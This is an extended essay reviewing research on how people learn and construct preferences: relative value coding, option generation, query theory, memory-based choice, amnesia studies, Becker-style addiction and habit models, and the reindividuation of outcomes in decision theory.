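People learn values differently when they expect to need them elsewhere. In *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands* (2022), Juechems, Altun and colleagues asked volunteers to advise manufacturers of replica cars and antiques. The volunteers learned the market prices of six items in three fixed pairs by clicking on them to see sample sales, then recommended which items to make. One group chose only within the original pairs, while the other also had to choose between items from different pairs.

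Both groups then learned about six new items in fixed pairs, using the same procedure as before. The only difference was that one group had reason to expect to choose between items from different pairs. After another round of recommendations, everyone took a surprise test of every possible pair.

The group that expected such choices got about 11 percentage points more of them right. In the most revealing choices, volunteers compared an item that sold for 280 on average with items that sold for 300 and 320. The 280 item had been the more expensive one in its pair, next to an item that sold for 250, while the other two had each been the cheaper one in theirs. Volunteers who had only ever chosen within pairs tended to prefer the 280 item, as relative coding predicts. The others slightly preferred the 300 and 320 items.

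That experiment had only 46 people in its final sample, but a second experiment, run online with 224 people, gave similar results. The group that expected choices across pairs had also just practised making them with the new items, during the second round of recommendations. They got no feedback, but the practice may have helped them work out how the items compared. The study therefore doesn't fully separate how people learn values from how they use what they have learned. Many people who didn't need absolute values seemed to learn them anyway, and some who needed them did not.

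Nothing in the learning rounds of the 11-country experiment suggested that participants would ever have to compare symbols from different pairs. The experiment therefore shows only how people in many countries learn when settings seem separate, and Juechems and colleagues give good reason to think that people can learn in other ways.

They also bear on Vlaev's proposal that choices are often consistent within a context but not between contexts. He traces this pattern largely to people's inability to represent absolute magnitudes of loudness, money or probability. In his view, people can sometimes reason from one context to another, for instance by buying a camera from the company that made their reliable television, but such links are sparse and hard to create.

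The symbol experiments fit the pattern he describes. In the 11-country study, participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time within their original pairs, then made choices across pairs that no ranking by average payoff could explain. But "inability" is too strong, because a purely relative model failed to predict the choices of Bavard's participants, and Juechems's volunteers retained more about absolute prices when they had a use for them. A more plausible version of the proposal is that people tend to learn enough to choose well in the settings they expect, and choose inconsistently when those expectations are wrong.

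Suppose two people have made identical choices at work for years, but one of them has changed jobs several times and expects to do so again. She may have learned more about how good her options are by outside standards, so her preferences could carry over better to a new job. Someone trying to forecast their choices could not detect this difference from the choices they make in their current jobs.

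### Which options come to mind

Outside the laboratory, people often have to think of the options themselves. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues studied how people do this in nine experiments with 3,972 participants. They propose that the mind keeps a rough average of how good each option has been and uses it to suggest a few candidates, and that the person then considers how well each one suits the present situation.

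In one experiment, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner, and then listed every food that had come to mind. They rated 66 percent of those foods above average in general, but only 49 percent were above average for someone with those restrictions. By contrast, 85 percent of their final choices were above average for the situation. How much people generally liked a food had no clear effect on which of the listed foods they chose.

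A follow-up tested whether people were simply thinking of the foods they ate most often. How often they ate a food had some effect, but how much they liked it predicted considerably better whether it came to mind.

In another set of experiments, participants first learned that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, so the best answer was May. Although they were told that the earlier points no longer mattered, months with more points were more likely to come to mind. Among the months that did come to mind, points made no clear difference to the final choice.

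The effect was small. In the first three of these experiments, the estimated odds of thinking of a 12-point month were about 1.3 to 1.4 times those of thinking of a 1-point month. The worst months also came to mind slightly more often than mediocre ones, perhaps because extremes are memorable. When participants lost points for the months instead of gaining them, value had no clear effect.

The past had a stronger influence when Morris and colleagues asked people to name the meal they would least like someone to cook for them. Meals they liked often came to mind, more than six times as often as disliked meals did for people asked to name their favourite. The people asked for their least favourite still chose sensibly from the meals they had thought of.

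Nobody can weigh up a thousand possible dinners, and what was good before is usually good now, so it makes sense to start with past favourites, even if that sometimes means thinking of steak when one needs soup. In a simulation by Morris and colleagues with 1,000 options, considering an option took 1 unit of time and carrying it out took 25. As long as past and present values were only partly related, it was best to consider between 2 and 12 of the options with the highest past values.

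A value learned in one setting can affect choices in another by influencing which options come to mind, even if the person judges those options only by her current needs. Someone who cooks scrambled eggs after surgery may prefer them to lentil soup, or she may not have thought of the soup. Offering her a menu with both would show which explanation is right. A model trained on what people choose from menus may be wrong about what they choose when they have to come up with the options themselves.

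### From symbols to honesty

Honesty and loyalty differ from these symbols. The symbols meant nothing to participants before the experiment, the learning period was short, and each win was worth at most a euro, often only a few cents. A person learns about honesty over many years, from parents, friends and stories as well as from its consequences. She meets it in so many settings that she has reason to learn something that applies to all of them. She can also follow a rule such as "never lie" without estimating how well lying has worked.

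She can also put the options into words. In the 11-country experiment, written descriptions removed much of the problem. People depend less on impressions from trial and error when they can say what they are choosing between.

Relative coding could still affect how honest an action feels. Imagine a salesman who spent ten years at a firm where his colleagues lied to customers about faults in used cars. He never lied, but he didn't mention the faults either, and he came to think of himself as honest. He then joins a firm where some people show customers every fault and others mention only the serious ones. If he learned what counts as honest by comparison with his old colleagues, keeping quiet may still feel more honest to him than mentioning only the serious faults, just as the 3 seemed better than the 8. He would probably see the mistake if someone described the three policies side by side,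 but during a sale he may go by his feeling that keeping quiet is honest.

How long this lasted would depend on the response the salesman got. Klein's participants started to correct themselves within a few rounds because they saw the result of every choice. A customer who doesn't know about a fault can't object to the salesman's silence, so the salesman might keep quiet about faults for years.

The experiments by Morris and colleagues are somewhat closer to real values, because many of them used foods that people already liked or disliked. If the same process applies to moral choices, someone who once lied successfully may keep thinking of lies in a new job and reject them each time, so her colleagues would see only her honesty. But participants were choosing imaginary dinners, which is very different from deciding whether to deceive a friend.

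Together, the experiments are good evidence that what people learn about options by trial and error may not carry over intact to a new setting, at least when they had no reason to expect the change. They are much weaker evidence about moral values. Shard theory likewise predicts that values are strongest in the circumstances where past rewards reinforced them, but it doesn't specify how that strength depends on which other options were available.

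Researchers could test the idea by following people who change jobs. They would compare newcomers who had been equally honest in their old jobs, some among dishonest colleagues and others among scrupulous ones, much as Klein compared two equally good symbols with different partners. If people learn to value their honesty relative to their colleagues', those from dishonest workplaces should at first be more satisfied with their own conduct.

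## What does memory contribute to a preference?

The salesman who keeps quiet about faults has a feeling about doing so before any customer walks in. For many other choices, people have nothing so definite. Someone asked for the lowest price she would take for her coffee mug has probably never thought about it, but she can answer within seconds. Psychologists call this a constructed preference because she works it out when asked instead of retrieving it from a stored ranking.

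In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson argue that people construct a preference by retrieving their past reactions to similar things, rather than by inventing it. This process is less orderly than consulting a fixed utility function, because some memories come to mind more easily than others and retrieving one affects which come next.

Weber and Johnson cite a 1997 study by Adrian North and two colleagues, who played French and German music on alternate days beside a supermarket's wine display. French wine outsold German by 40 bottles to 8 on the French days, and German outsold French by 22 to 12 on the German days. Most of the shoppers who answered questions afterwards denied that the music had influenced them. But 82 bottles is a small sample, and other results of this kind have failed to replicate. Weber and Johnson also cite an experiment in which reading words about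 old age made people walk more slowly. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues did not find this effect in 2012 when they timed the walkers with automatic sensors.

### A series of silent questions

According to query theory, which Weber and Johnson helped to develop, people construct a preference by asking themselves a series of questions and answering them from memory, usually without noticing. They look for one kind of reason at a time, and the task influences which kind they look for first. Someone picking one of three CDs starts with what she likes about each, whereas someone rejecting one starts with what she dislikes. A homeowner setting a price thinks of the house's good points first, while a buyer may begin with the drawbacks.

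The order matters because retrieving some memories makes competing ones harder to retrieve for a while. Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has just moved and has almost recalled her new telephone number when a clerk reads out her old one. She then can't recall the new number at all. In the same way, a mug's owner who first thinks of several good things about it will come up with fewer reasons to prefer the money than if she had started with those reasons.

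Suppose she has four reasons for wanting the mug and four for wanting the money. She recalls all four reasons for the option she asks herself about first, but only two for the other. Her price is $5, plus $1 for each reason she recalls for the mug, minus $1 for each reason she recalls for the money. Her price is therefore $5 + $4 − $2 = $7 if she starts with the mug, and $5 + $2 − $4 = $3 if she starts with the money.

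In a 1990 study, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to some students and asked for their lowest selling price. Other students, who had no mug, chose between receiving one and receiving various sums of money. The sellers' median price was $7.12, but the choosers valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or some money, so the difference is hard to explain if people simply look up what a mug is worth to them. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases.

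In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan offered query theory as another explanation. They had people list their thoughts while deciding on a price. Sellers and choosers thought of different things in a different order, and their thoughts predicted their prices. When the researchers had both groups consider the two kinds of reason in the opposite of their usual order, the gap between their prices disappeared. Changing the order could also produce a similar gap among people who didn't own a mug.

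Similarly, people want more money to put off a reward than they will give up to receive it sooner. Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) examined this in three experiments in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*. In the first, people listed their thoughts about receiving a gift certificate earlier or later. Those considering a delay tended to think first of reasons to have it now, while those considering an earlier date tended to think first of reasons to wait. People who listed more impatient thoughts, and listed them earlier, made more impatient choices.

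Lists like these are weak evidence on their own, since people may decide first and then think of reasons to justify the decision. The second experiment addressed this objection by changing the order in which participants listed their reasons. The difference between delaying and speeding up appeared as before when they used the normal order, but disappeared when they used the reverse order. A third experiment used an indirect test of memory, and its results fitted the idea that the first set of reasons interferes with retrieving the second.

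Reversing the order removed both effects but did not reverse them. If order were the only cause, sellers who began with the money should have named $3 and choosers who began with the mug $7. If order and some other cause, such as loss aversion, simply add together, reversing the order would cancel the gap exactly when each accounted for half of it. It is also possible that participants had silently run through their usual questions before they began the list. Either way, the experiments are good evidence that what a person retrieves first can change her preference within minutes.

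### Choosing by resemblance to past options

People can also remember whole options and how much they liked them. Someone who was happy with her last pair of light running shoes may want another pair like them, without working out how much weight matters to her. Jarecki and Rieskamp (2022), in *Comparing attribute-based and memory-based preferential choice*, tested this idea, which they call memory-based value theory, against the more usual view that people add up an option's features. The usual view gives each feature a fixed weight, like the models in the kidney studies. In the memory-based theory, the value of a new option is an average of the values of remembered ones, and those that resemble it most count most:

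V(new) = Σ similarity(new, old) × V(old) / Σ similarity(new, old)

similarity(new, old) = exp(−k × share of features on which they differ)

In the first experiment, 32 people chose between pens and sums of money. The 16 pens differed in four features, such as ink colour and whether they had a cap. Participants priced eight of the pens and made 80 choices involving them, then made another 80 choices in which the other eight pens also appeared. In the second experiment, 28 people did much the same with cereal bars that contained different combinations of cinnamon, plum, almond and chia seeds. They tasted a small cube of each of the first eight bars. One choice or price counted for real, so a participant might go home with a pen or a bar.

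The average k for the cereal bars was 9.36, so each difference in ingredients cuts the similarity to about a tenth. Suppose a woman has tasted a bar with plum and cinnamon, worth 2 francs to her, and one with plum alone, worth 1 franc. A new bar contains plum, cinnamon and almond, so it differs from the first by one ingredient and from the second by two. Its value to her is (0.1 × 2 + 0.01 × 1)/0.11, or about 1.91 francs, which is close to the value of the bar it most resembles.

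The memory-based model gave the best predictions for 18 to 20 of the 32 people who chose pens and 24 or 25 of the 28 who chose cereal bars (the paper's own counts differ slightly). Jarecki and Rieskamp suggest that people rely more on memory when they have tried the options themselves. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different products, and one took place online and the other in a laboratory.

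The memory-based model's advantage is smaller than these counts make it seem. It correctly predicted 78 percent of the choices about pens and 81 percent of those about cereal bars, compared with 76 and 79 percent for the weighted model. It did much better on the measure used for the counts, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The weighted model had to estimate all its weights from choices about eight options, and for some people this produced extreme weights and nearly certain predictions that were wrong. The memory-based model also started with the price that each person had put on each option.

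If the theory is right, two people can value the same new bar differently because they have tasted different bars before, even if they would have agreed about all of those earlier bars. But the experiments don't show that anyone recalled the tasting itself. A person could forget the tasting and keep only an impression that bars with plum and cinnamon are good.

### How choosing makes preferences steadier

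If people construct preferences from memory, those with more relevant experience should give steadier answers. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tested this in *Constructing Stable Preferences* by asking 84 students to choose between unpleasant noises, a kind of choice they knew nothing about. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points the listener earned for putting up with them. One group began by reading descriptions of noises, and another also heard them. A third group began with easy choices, between two identical noises that earned different numbers of points. The fourth began with hard choices, for instance between a louder noise and a longer one.

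Everyone then chose between new noises in 45 pairs, listened to the ones they chose, and finally rated all the new noises. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted the person's final ratings. Among students who had begun by just listening, contradictions fell from 35 percent of the first nine choices to 21 percent of the last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices steadied preferences fastest. However, none of their planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in total contradictions.

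The students who had begun with easy choices were more confident than those who had begun with hard ones, though their preferences were no steadier. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that these students took the ease of the choices as a sign that they knew what they liked. People's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will choose the same thing again.

In a second study, 182 students gave ranges for how much features such as price and memory should count when the average student buys a computer or another familiar product. Those who had first chosen between two products gave somewhat narrower ranges, but the difference was borderline. In the third study, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and later rated all the ovens. Their choices contradicted their ratings 60 percent of the time in the first half and 49 percent in the second, and they became faster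 at choosing.

Picking at random from three ovens would contradict the ratings about 67 percent of the time, so these students started out barely more consistent than chance. Because they rated the ovens at the end of the session, their later choices were closer in time to the ratings and would match them better even if their preferences kept drifting at the same rate. Asking them to rate the ovens both before and after choosing would have helped to show whether their preferences had become more stable.

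Choosing may therefore affect the preferences researchers are trying to measure, and even asking a question can have an effect. Weber and Johnson cite research by Vicki Morwitz and colleagues in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer increased purchases over the following months by about a third. Such effects may be why some people in the kidney studies came to rely more on a single feature.

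Experience can also change what people like. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that many people start with light, sweet beers and later come to prefer bitter ones. A new drinker's choices may be erratic because she hasn't yet worked out what she wants, but even if she chose sweet beer every time, she might want something else in five years.

### What people with amnesia come to like

Someone can know that she likes bitter beer without remembering any particular time she drank it. Researchers have studied whether preferences require such episodic memories by looking at people who have largely lost the ability to form them.

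Korsakoff's syndrome is brain damage caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. Patients have great difficulty remembering anything that has happened since they became ill, and often much that happened before. Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, played unfamiliar melodies to such patients. Five minutes later, the patients preferred these melodies to new ones by as much as people with normal memory did, but they were much worse at recognising which melodies they had heard.

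The patients also saw photographs of two men and heard stories about their lives that portrayed one as good and the other as bad. About 20 days later, the patients could recall almost nothing from the stories, but 78 percent of them preferred the good man. Their ratings of the two men were less extreme than those of people with normal memory. This may be because remembering the stories strengthens an impression, or because the patients formed weaker impressions in the first place.

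Studies of such patients are usually small, and 78 percent could be as few as seven people out of nine. A group of nine guessing at random would do at least that well 9 percent of the time. Other studies point the same way, though. Douglas and Wilkinson (1993), in *Evidence of normal emotional responsiveness in alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome*, compared patients' memories and their ratings of faces with those of former heavy drinkers and light drinkers, and concluded that the patients responded normally to emotional material despite profound memory loss. In the same year, Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio described a severely amnesic man who had met one person who was always kind to him and another who was unpleasant. He couldn't recognise either afterwards, but when choosing whom to go to for a treat, he tended to pick the kind one's photograph.

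Habits can survive amnesia in a similar way. In 2005 Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire reported on two men with profound amnesia who learned, over many weeks, which object to choose in each of eight pairs. At the start of every session, neither man could describe the task or the objects. Their performance collapsed when the researchers changed the format of the task, so they could apparently use what they had learned only in the original format.

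Some preferences are harder to acquire without normal memory. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks. Two of the decks offer large wins but lose money overall, and most healthy players gradually come to prefer the other two. A review of brain-damage studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events, did not develop this preference, even when there was no delay between cards.

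One possible reason is that the stories about the good man all gave the same impression, whereas every deck brings both wins and losses. Mixed results can't be the whole problem, though, because in 1994 Barbara Knowlton, Larry Squire and Mark Gluck found that amnesic patients could begin to learn to forecast imaginary weather from cards that predicted it correctly only some of the time. The decks may be harder because players have to weigh an occasional large loss against many earlier wins.

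### Slower and less consistent choices

Amnesia might also affect choices between things a person has known for decades. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) tested six amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, and 14 healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone first rated how much they valued familiar foods, then chose between pairs of them. The patients clearly tended to choose the foods they had valued more highly, so they still had preferences. But they went against their own ratings more often than the healthy people did, and took almost twice as long to choose.

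General slowness doesn't explain this. The patients were about as fast and accurate as everyone else at deciding whether displays of flickering dots were mostly blue or mostly yellow, and some of those displays were very hard to judge.

In a larger study, *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) looked for choices that contradict each other. Someone who prefers a Rolo to a Bounty and a Bounty to a Mars should prefer a Rolo to a Mars. With three bars there are eight possible patterns of choice, two of which are circular, so random choices would be circular 25 percent of the time. As a comparison, they also asked people which of two numbers was larger.

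| Group | Circular choices between bars, average | Circular choices between bars, median | Circular answers about numbers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 people with epilepsy and hippocampal damage | 6.1% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 30 people with epilepsy that began elsewhere in the brain | 3.4% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 30 healthy people | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

The second group makes it less likely that epilepsy or its medication caused the difference. Among the 16 patients whose brain scans were available, those with more damage to the hippocampus made more circular choices (a correlation of 0.68). Enkavi and colleagues found little sign that patients contradicted themselves because they forgot their earlier answers. Circular choices were more common when the three decisions were further apart, but this spacing affected the patients no more than the others.

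Enkavi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing numbers was much easier than choosing between bars, so their patients might have struggled with any difficult decision. Bakkour's dot task helps address this concern, because the patients in that study had no trouble with difficult decisions about colour.

These studies show that damage to the hippocampus makes choices noisier, but not that healthy people choose a chocolate bar by recalling occasions when they ate one. The hippocampus also helps people imagine future events and compare things with several features. A patient may hesitate because she can't picture eating the crisps, and Bakkour and colleagues say they can't tell which of these processes was responsible. In Enkavi's study, about 94 percent of the patients' sets of three choices were still consistent, so preferences for familiar foods seem to depend mostly on other parts of the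 brain.

### Remembered events and what else they leave behind

The amnesia studies show that an event can change what someone likes even if she can't remember it. In 2017, Aaron Bornstein and colleagues tested whether remembering an event can also change a choice by reminding people of particular past choices. Their participants repeatedly chose between slot machines, and each choice came with its own picture. Seeing a picture again later made people more likely to return to the machine they had chosen on that occasion if it had paid out, and less likely if it had not.

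The mug and delay experiments are less direct evidence of this. They show that what people retrieve while deciding affects the decision, but a reason such as "I already have enough mugs" needn't come from any particular event. The cereal bar experiment likewise doesn't show whether people remember tasting each bar or have kept only a liking for it.

An event can leave both a memory and a feeling, and the two can conflict. In the early 1970s the psychologist Martin Seligman described eating steak with béarnaise sauce and being violently sick that night. He soon learned that a colleague had the same stomach flu, and his own wife had eaten the sauce without falling ill. He remembered the evening well and knew the sauce was harmless, but it still disgusted him.

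The memory could help him make decisions that the disgust couldn't, such as whether the restaurant was quiet enough for a business dinner or whether the sauce was safe to serve to a guest. But someone trying to predict what he would order for himself would be better off knowing about the disgust, and wouldn't need to know how he had acquired it.

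## Can one utility function absorb context and history?

Martin Seligman stopped liking béarnaise sauce after one bad night. Most people would say that his tastes had changed, but many economists would say that he still wanted a pleasant dinner and the sauce could no longer give him one. If every effect of experience can be described this way, a single utility function could cover a person's whole life, as long as it took her past experiences into account.

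The best-known defence of this idea is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), in which Stigler and Becker compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Their argument is mostly about method, and they don't claim to prove that tastes are fixed. They argue that a change in taste could account for any new behaviour, so an economist who cites one hasn't explained the behaviour. If she assumes that tastes are fixed, she has to look for a change in prices, incomes or skills, and others can check her explanation.

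### Fixed tastes and changing skills

In Stigler and Becker's model, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, such as the enjoyment of music. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want. Stigler and Becker reply that a listener's taste for musical enjoyment stays the same, but she gets better at producing it.

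Suppose her enjoyment equals the hours she listens multiplied by her skill, and that she could earn $20 an hour by working instead. When her skill is 1, each unit of enjoyment takes an hour and costs her $20. Once practice has raised her skill to 2, a unit takes half an hour and costs $10, so she consumes more. Her early listening is also an investment, so Stigler and Becker reduce its cost by the value of the time it will save her later.

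Heroin works the other way round, because each dose reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria. Suppose his capacity halves, so that the same euphoria takes twice as much heroin. If he settles for 20 percent less euphoria, he needs 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 times, as much heroin as before, even though his preferences haven't changed. If he had been willing to accept 60 percent less, he would have used only 0.8 times as much. So in this model, use grows only if people are reluctant to give up euphoria when it takes more heroin to produce. Stigler and Becker argue that insensitivity to price causes addiction, rather than the reverse, as people usually assume.

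They treat habit as a way to save effort. Someone who compares shops before every purchase wastes time, and someone who never compares them ends up overpaying. In their model, the best number of purchases between searches is approximately

r = √[2C / (δ × p)]

where C is the cost of a search, p is the price of the item, and δ is the rate at which the last good deal goes out of date. If a search takes $9 worth of time, the item costs $50 and the deal gets 1 percent worse with each purchase, she should go to the same shop six times before she looks around again. An observer might think she was loyal to it.

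Stigler and Becker also explain why young people adapt more than old people when their surroundings change for good. Learning new ways takes effort, and the young have more years to benefit from it and less knowledge tied to the old ways. By this account, Hannah, who left her strict community at 20, could have had the same basic wants as her parents. If they had moved to the city with her, they would have changed less because they had less to gain.

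A commentary in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker have ruled out changes in taste by definition. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, she would normally say that her tastes had changed, whereas Stigler and Becker would say that her "consumption capital" had. The objection is fair wherever nobody can measure this capital separately, since a suitable amount of it could then explain any behaviour. It is weaker against their account of addiction, which predicts how consumption responds to prices. A tax should have a relatively small effect on consumption when the addiction is to a harmful drug, and a larger effect when it builds up skill, as tennis does. Stigler and Becker admit that they can't explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

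### Different histories, same preferences

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, gave this capital a definite form. In their model, past consumption affects present enjoyment only through a stock, which grows by whatever the person consumes and loses a fixed share of itself as time passes. They also let people spend money on changing the stock directly. Without that, and counting in whole months, the rule is:

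S(t) = (1 − δ) × S(t−1) + c(t)

Here S(t) is the stock at the end of month t, c(t) is consumption during the month, and δ is the share of the old stock that disappears.

Suppose Ana and Beth have never drunk coffee. Ana then drinks four cups a day for a month and none the next month, while Beth drinks none in the first month and two cups a day in the second. If half the stock disappears each month, Ana's goes from 4 to 2 and Beth's goes from 0 to 2. Because their stocks are now equal, the model predicts that they have the same preferences about coffee, if they are alike in other respects. Their stocks will stay equal if they drink the same amount from now on.

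In this model the stock is a sufficient state, which means a summary of a person's history that predicts her preferences as well as the full history does:

P(choice | options, context, full history) = P(choice | options, context, S)

To forecast Ana's order, one would need only a single number instead of a record of every cup. Every history trivially has a sufficient state, because the complete history can serve as its own summary, so the claim that such a state exists is interesting only if the summary is short.

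Comparing Ana with Beth would barely test the model, since nobody knows δ in advance. If Ana wanted coffee more than Beth did, a researcher could conclude that only a quarter of the stock disappears each month, which would leave Ana with 3. But once one comparison has fixed δ, the model predicts the results of others. If (4, 0) has the same effect as (0, 2), then (4, 0, 0) must have the same effect as (0, 0, 1), because a quarter of the original 4 is left.

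Suppose the third-month comparison gives 1.25 instead of 1. The effect of coffee then fades at a rate that slows over time, which a single stock with a constant rate of loss can't reproduce, but two stocks could. For example, half of the effect might be a bodily tolerance that loses three quarters of its strength each month, and the other half a liking for the taste that loses one quarter. Of the original 4, 2 would remain after one month and 1.25 after two. The researcher would have to assign these histories at random, since people who give up coffee after a month of four cups a day usually have a reason, which could also affect their later choices.

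Some histories need less storage than they seem to. If Malmendier and Nagel's formula for lifetime returns is right, a forecaster of their investors needs only each person's age and one running average, rather than the stock market return for every year of her life. Her age, her previous average and the newest return are enough to update that average. With λ equal to 1, a 31-year-old's average gives 6.5 percent of the weight to last year's return and 93.5 percent to the average she had at 30.

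Becker and Murphy's model also shows how a brief event can have a lasting effect on someone whose utility function never changes. Take an invented drinker who consumes 0.7 times her previous stock minus 1 each month, and never less than zero. Since half the stock disappears, next month's stock is 1.2 times this month's, minus 1. At exactly 5 it stays where it is. From 4 it falls to 3.8 and then 3.56, and eventually she stops drinking. But suppose she starts at 4, gets divorced, and drinks 2 units more than usual that month. Her stock is then 5.8 and goes on rising, to 5.96 and then 6.15, long after the divorce is over. (Becker and Murphy's fuller version lets consumption level off at a high amount.)

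In the earlier notation, U(x, c, s), the function U is the same, but her current state s has changed, and with it her ranking of a drink against an evening without one.

Becker and Murphy assume that people foresee the effects of their drinking. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that this conflicts with the ambivalence of many addicts and their wish for more self-control. But even without foresight, past drinking could still affect a person only through the stock, which is a single number, and Becker and Murphy allow for people who ignore the future entirely.

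### Stocks of memories

People also enjoy remembering things. Minardi and Savochkin (2023), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, model someone who takes this into account when she compares plans. In their simplest version, she values a plan as follows:

V = Σ β^t × [u(f(t)) + m(t−1)]

m(t) = ψ(m(t−1), f(t))

f(t) is what she consumes in period t, u is how much she enjoys it at the time, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later periods count for less. m is her stock of memories, which is negative if they are unpleasant. The rule ψ works out the new stock from the old one and her latest experience, so nothing else about her past matters. Minardi and Savochkin call the stock the "sole state variable".

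They state axioms, which are conditions on how someone ranks plans, and show that a person who meets them chooses as if she had such a stock, rather than simply assuming it. An economist can also infer from her choices what is memorable to her, and so doesn't have to decide beforehand whether weddings or restaurant dinners are. Suppose a day at the sea gives her 6 units of enjoyment, the memory is worth 2 the next day, and β is 0.9. A plan that ends with that day is worth 6. If an empty day follows, the plan is worth 6 + 0.9 × 2, or 7.8, because she has time to look back. For someone who would forget the trip at once, the empty day adds nothing.

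A stock of memories like this can make a person happier without affecting what she prefers. Suppose half of her old memories fade each period and new ones add to the rest. Her memories of Venice contribute the same amount whether she spends this evening at the cinema or at home, so they don't affect her choice. Her past affects the ranking only if it changes how memorable the next experience will be, for instance because a fourth trip to Venice adds fewer new memories than the first. In Stigler and Becker's model the past has a more direct effect, since a skilled listener gets more out of each hour of music.

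One number is sometimes not enough to summarize a person's history. Psychologists have found that people often judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose someone scores a remembered trip by averaging the values of its best day and its last day. A trip with days worth 8 and then 2 scores 5, and so does a trip with two days worth 5. If each trip gets an extra day worth 6, the first trip's score rises to 7 because its best day is still 8, while the second trip's score rises only to 6. The best day and the last day together are a sufficient state, but the score alone is not, because two trips with the same score can end up with different scores after the same extra day.

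Minardi and Savochkin's general model covers this case by letting memory depend on the entire past. They also mention evidence that bad memories last longer than good ones, and suggest that retelling a story may keep it from fading at all. A model would need separate stocks to track these effects. Suppose a job left good memories worth 4 and bad ones worth −4. They cancel out today, but if over the next year the good ones lose half their strength and the bad ones a quarter, the total will be −1. The stock need not consist of memories in the ordinary sense, since people with severe amnesia can like things without recalling how they came to like them.

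### Apples during the week

In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a simpler way for preferences to depend on circumstances. His example is someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at the weekend. She might instead prefer oranges only if she has been eating apples all week and is bored of them. A utility function can represent either pattern if its inputs include the day of the week or the number of apples she has eaten recently.

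In a normal week the two patterns predict the same choice on Saturday, but they predict different choices if she spends Monday to Friday somewhere without apples. If her taste follows the calendar, she will still want an orange, but if it depends on boredom with apples, she will want an apple.

People may not know how their own preferences will change. Armstrong considers someone who wants apples today, will want oranges tomorrow, and wrongly expects to want apples again. If a researcher asks her today what she would like tomorrow, her answer will be sincere but wrong, so Armstrong recommends studying preferences over a period of time. She might also hold a more general preference for following her tastes as they change. Knowing this would help a friend who shops for her, since the friend could buy both fruits, but it would do little to help predict which one she will choose.

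### How finely should we describe the options?

So far the additions to the utility function have been small, such as a stock or the day of the week. But anyone can keep adding circumstances until no behaviour counts as inconsistent.

The philosopher John Broome illustrated the problem with a man called Maurice, an example that *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses at length. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and do nothing. His choices form a circle, so no single ranking of the three options fits them.

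The circle disappears if "staying at home" is really two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice can then have a consistent ranking:

home, not a coward > Rome > mountaineering > home, a coward

Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest, retold in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018), works the same way. The guest picks one of two pieces of fruit, and her host gets the other. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but she politely takes the small apple over the big one. Taking the big apple is rude only if it leaves her host with the small one, so it makes sense to count it as a different outcome in that case.

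Unfortunately, this method can remove any circle. Filipović invents an investor called Herb, who cares only about his returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If Herb counts "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. If nothing limits how finely people may describe outcomes, the rule against circular preferences excludes nothing. Mamou calls this the "emptiness problem".

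The problem is just as serious for someone who only wants to forecast choices. Suppose there are ten possible holidays, which make 45 pairs. If a person has one ranking of the ten, their nine choices between neighbours in the ranking predict the other 36. But if each holiday counts as a different outcome whenever the alternative changes, there are 90 outcomes, each appearing in only one pair. A forecaster could then observe 44 of the choices and still have no basis for predicting the last.

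Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home would be cowardly, Maurice may count it as a separate outcome. Filipović doubts that this rule can settle harder cases. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but expects to watch a documentary about mountains at home that evening and would feel silly doing that after turning down the real ones. To decide whether feeling silly makes this a different outcome, one already has to know whether it is rational for him to prefer the outcome without it. Filipović thinks it might be better to give up fine descriptions of outcomes and accept that consistency is required in some areas of life but not others.

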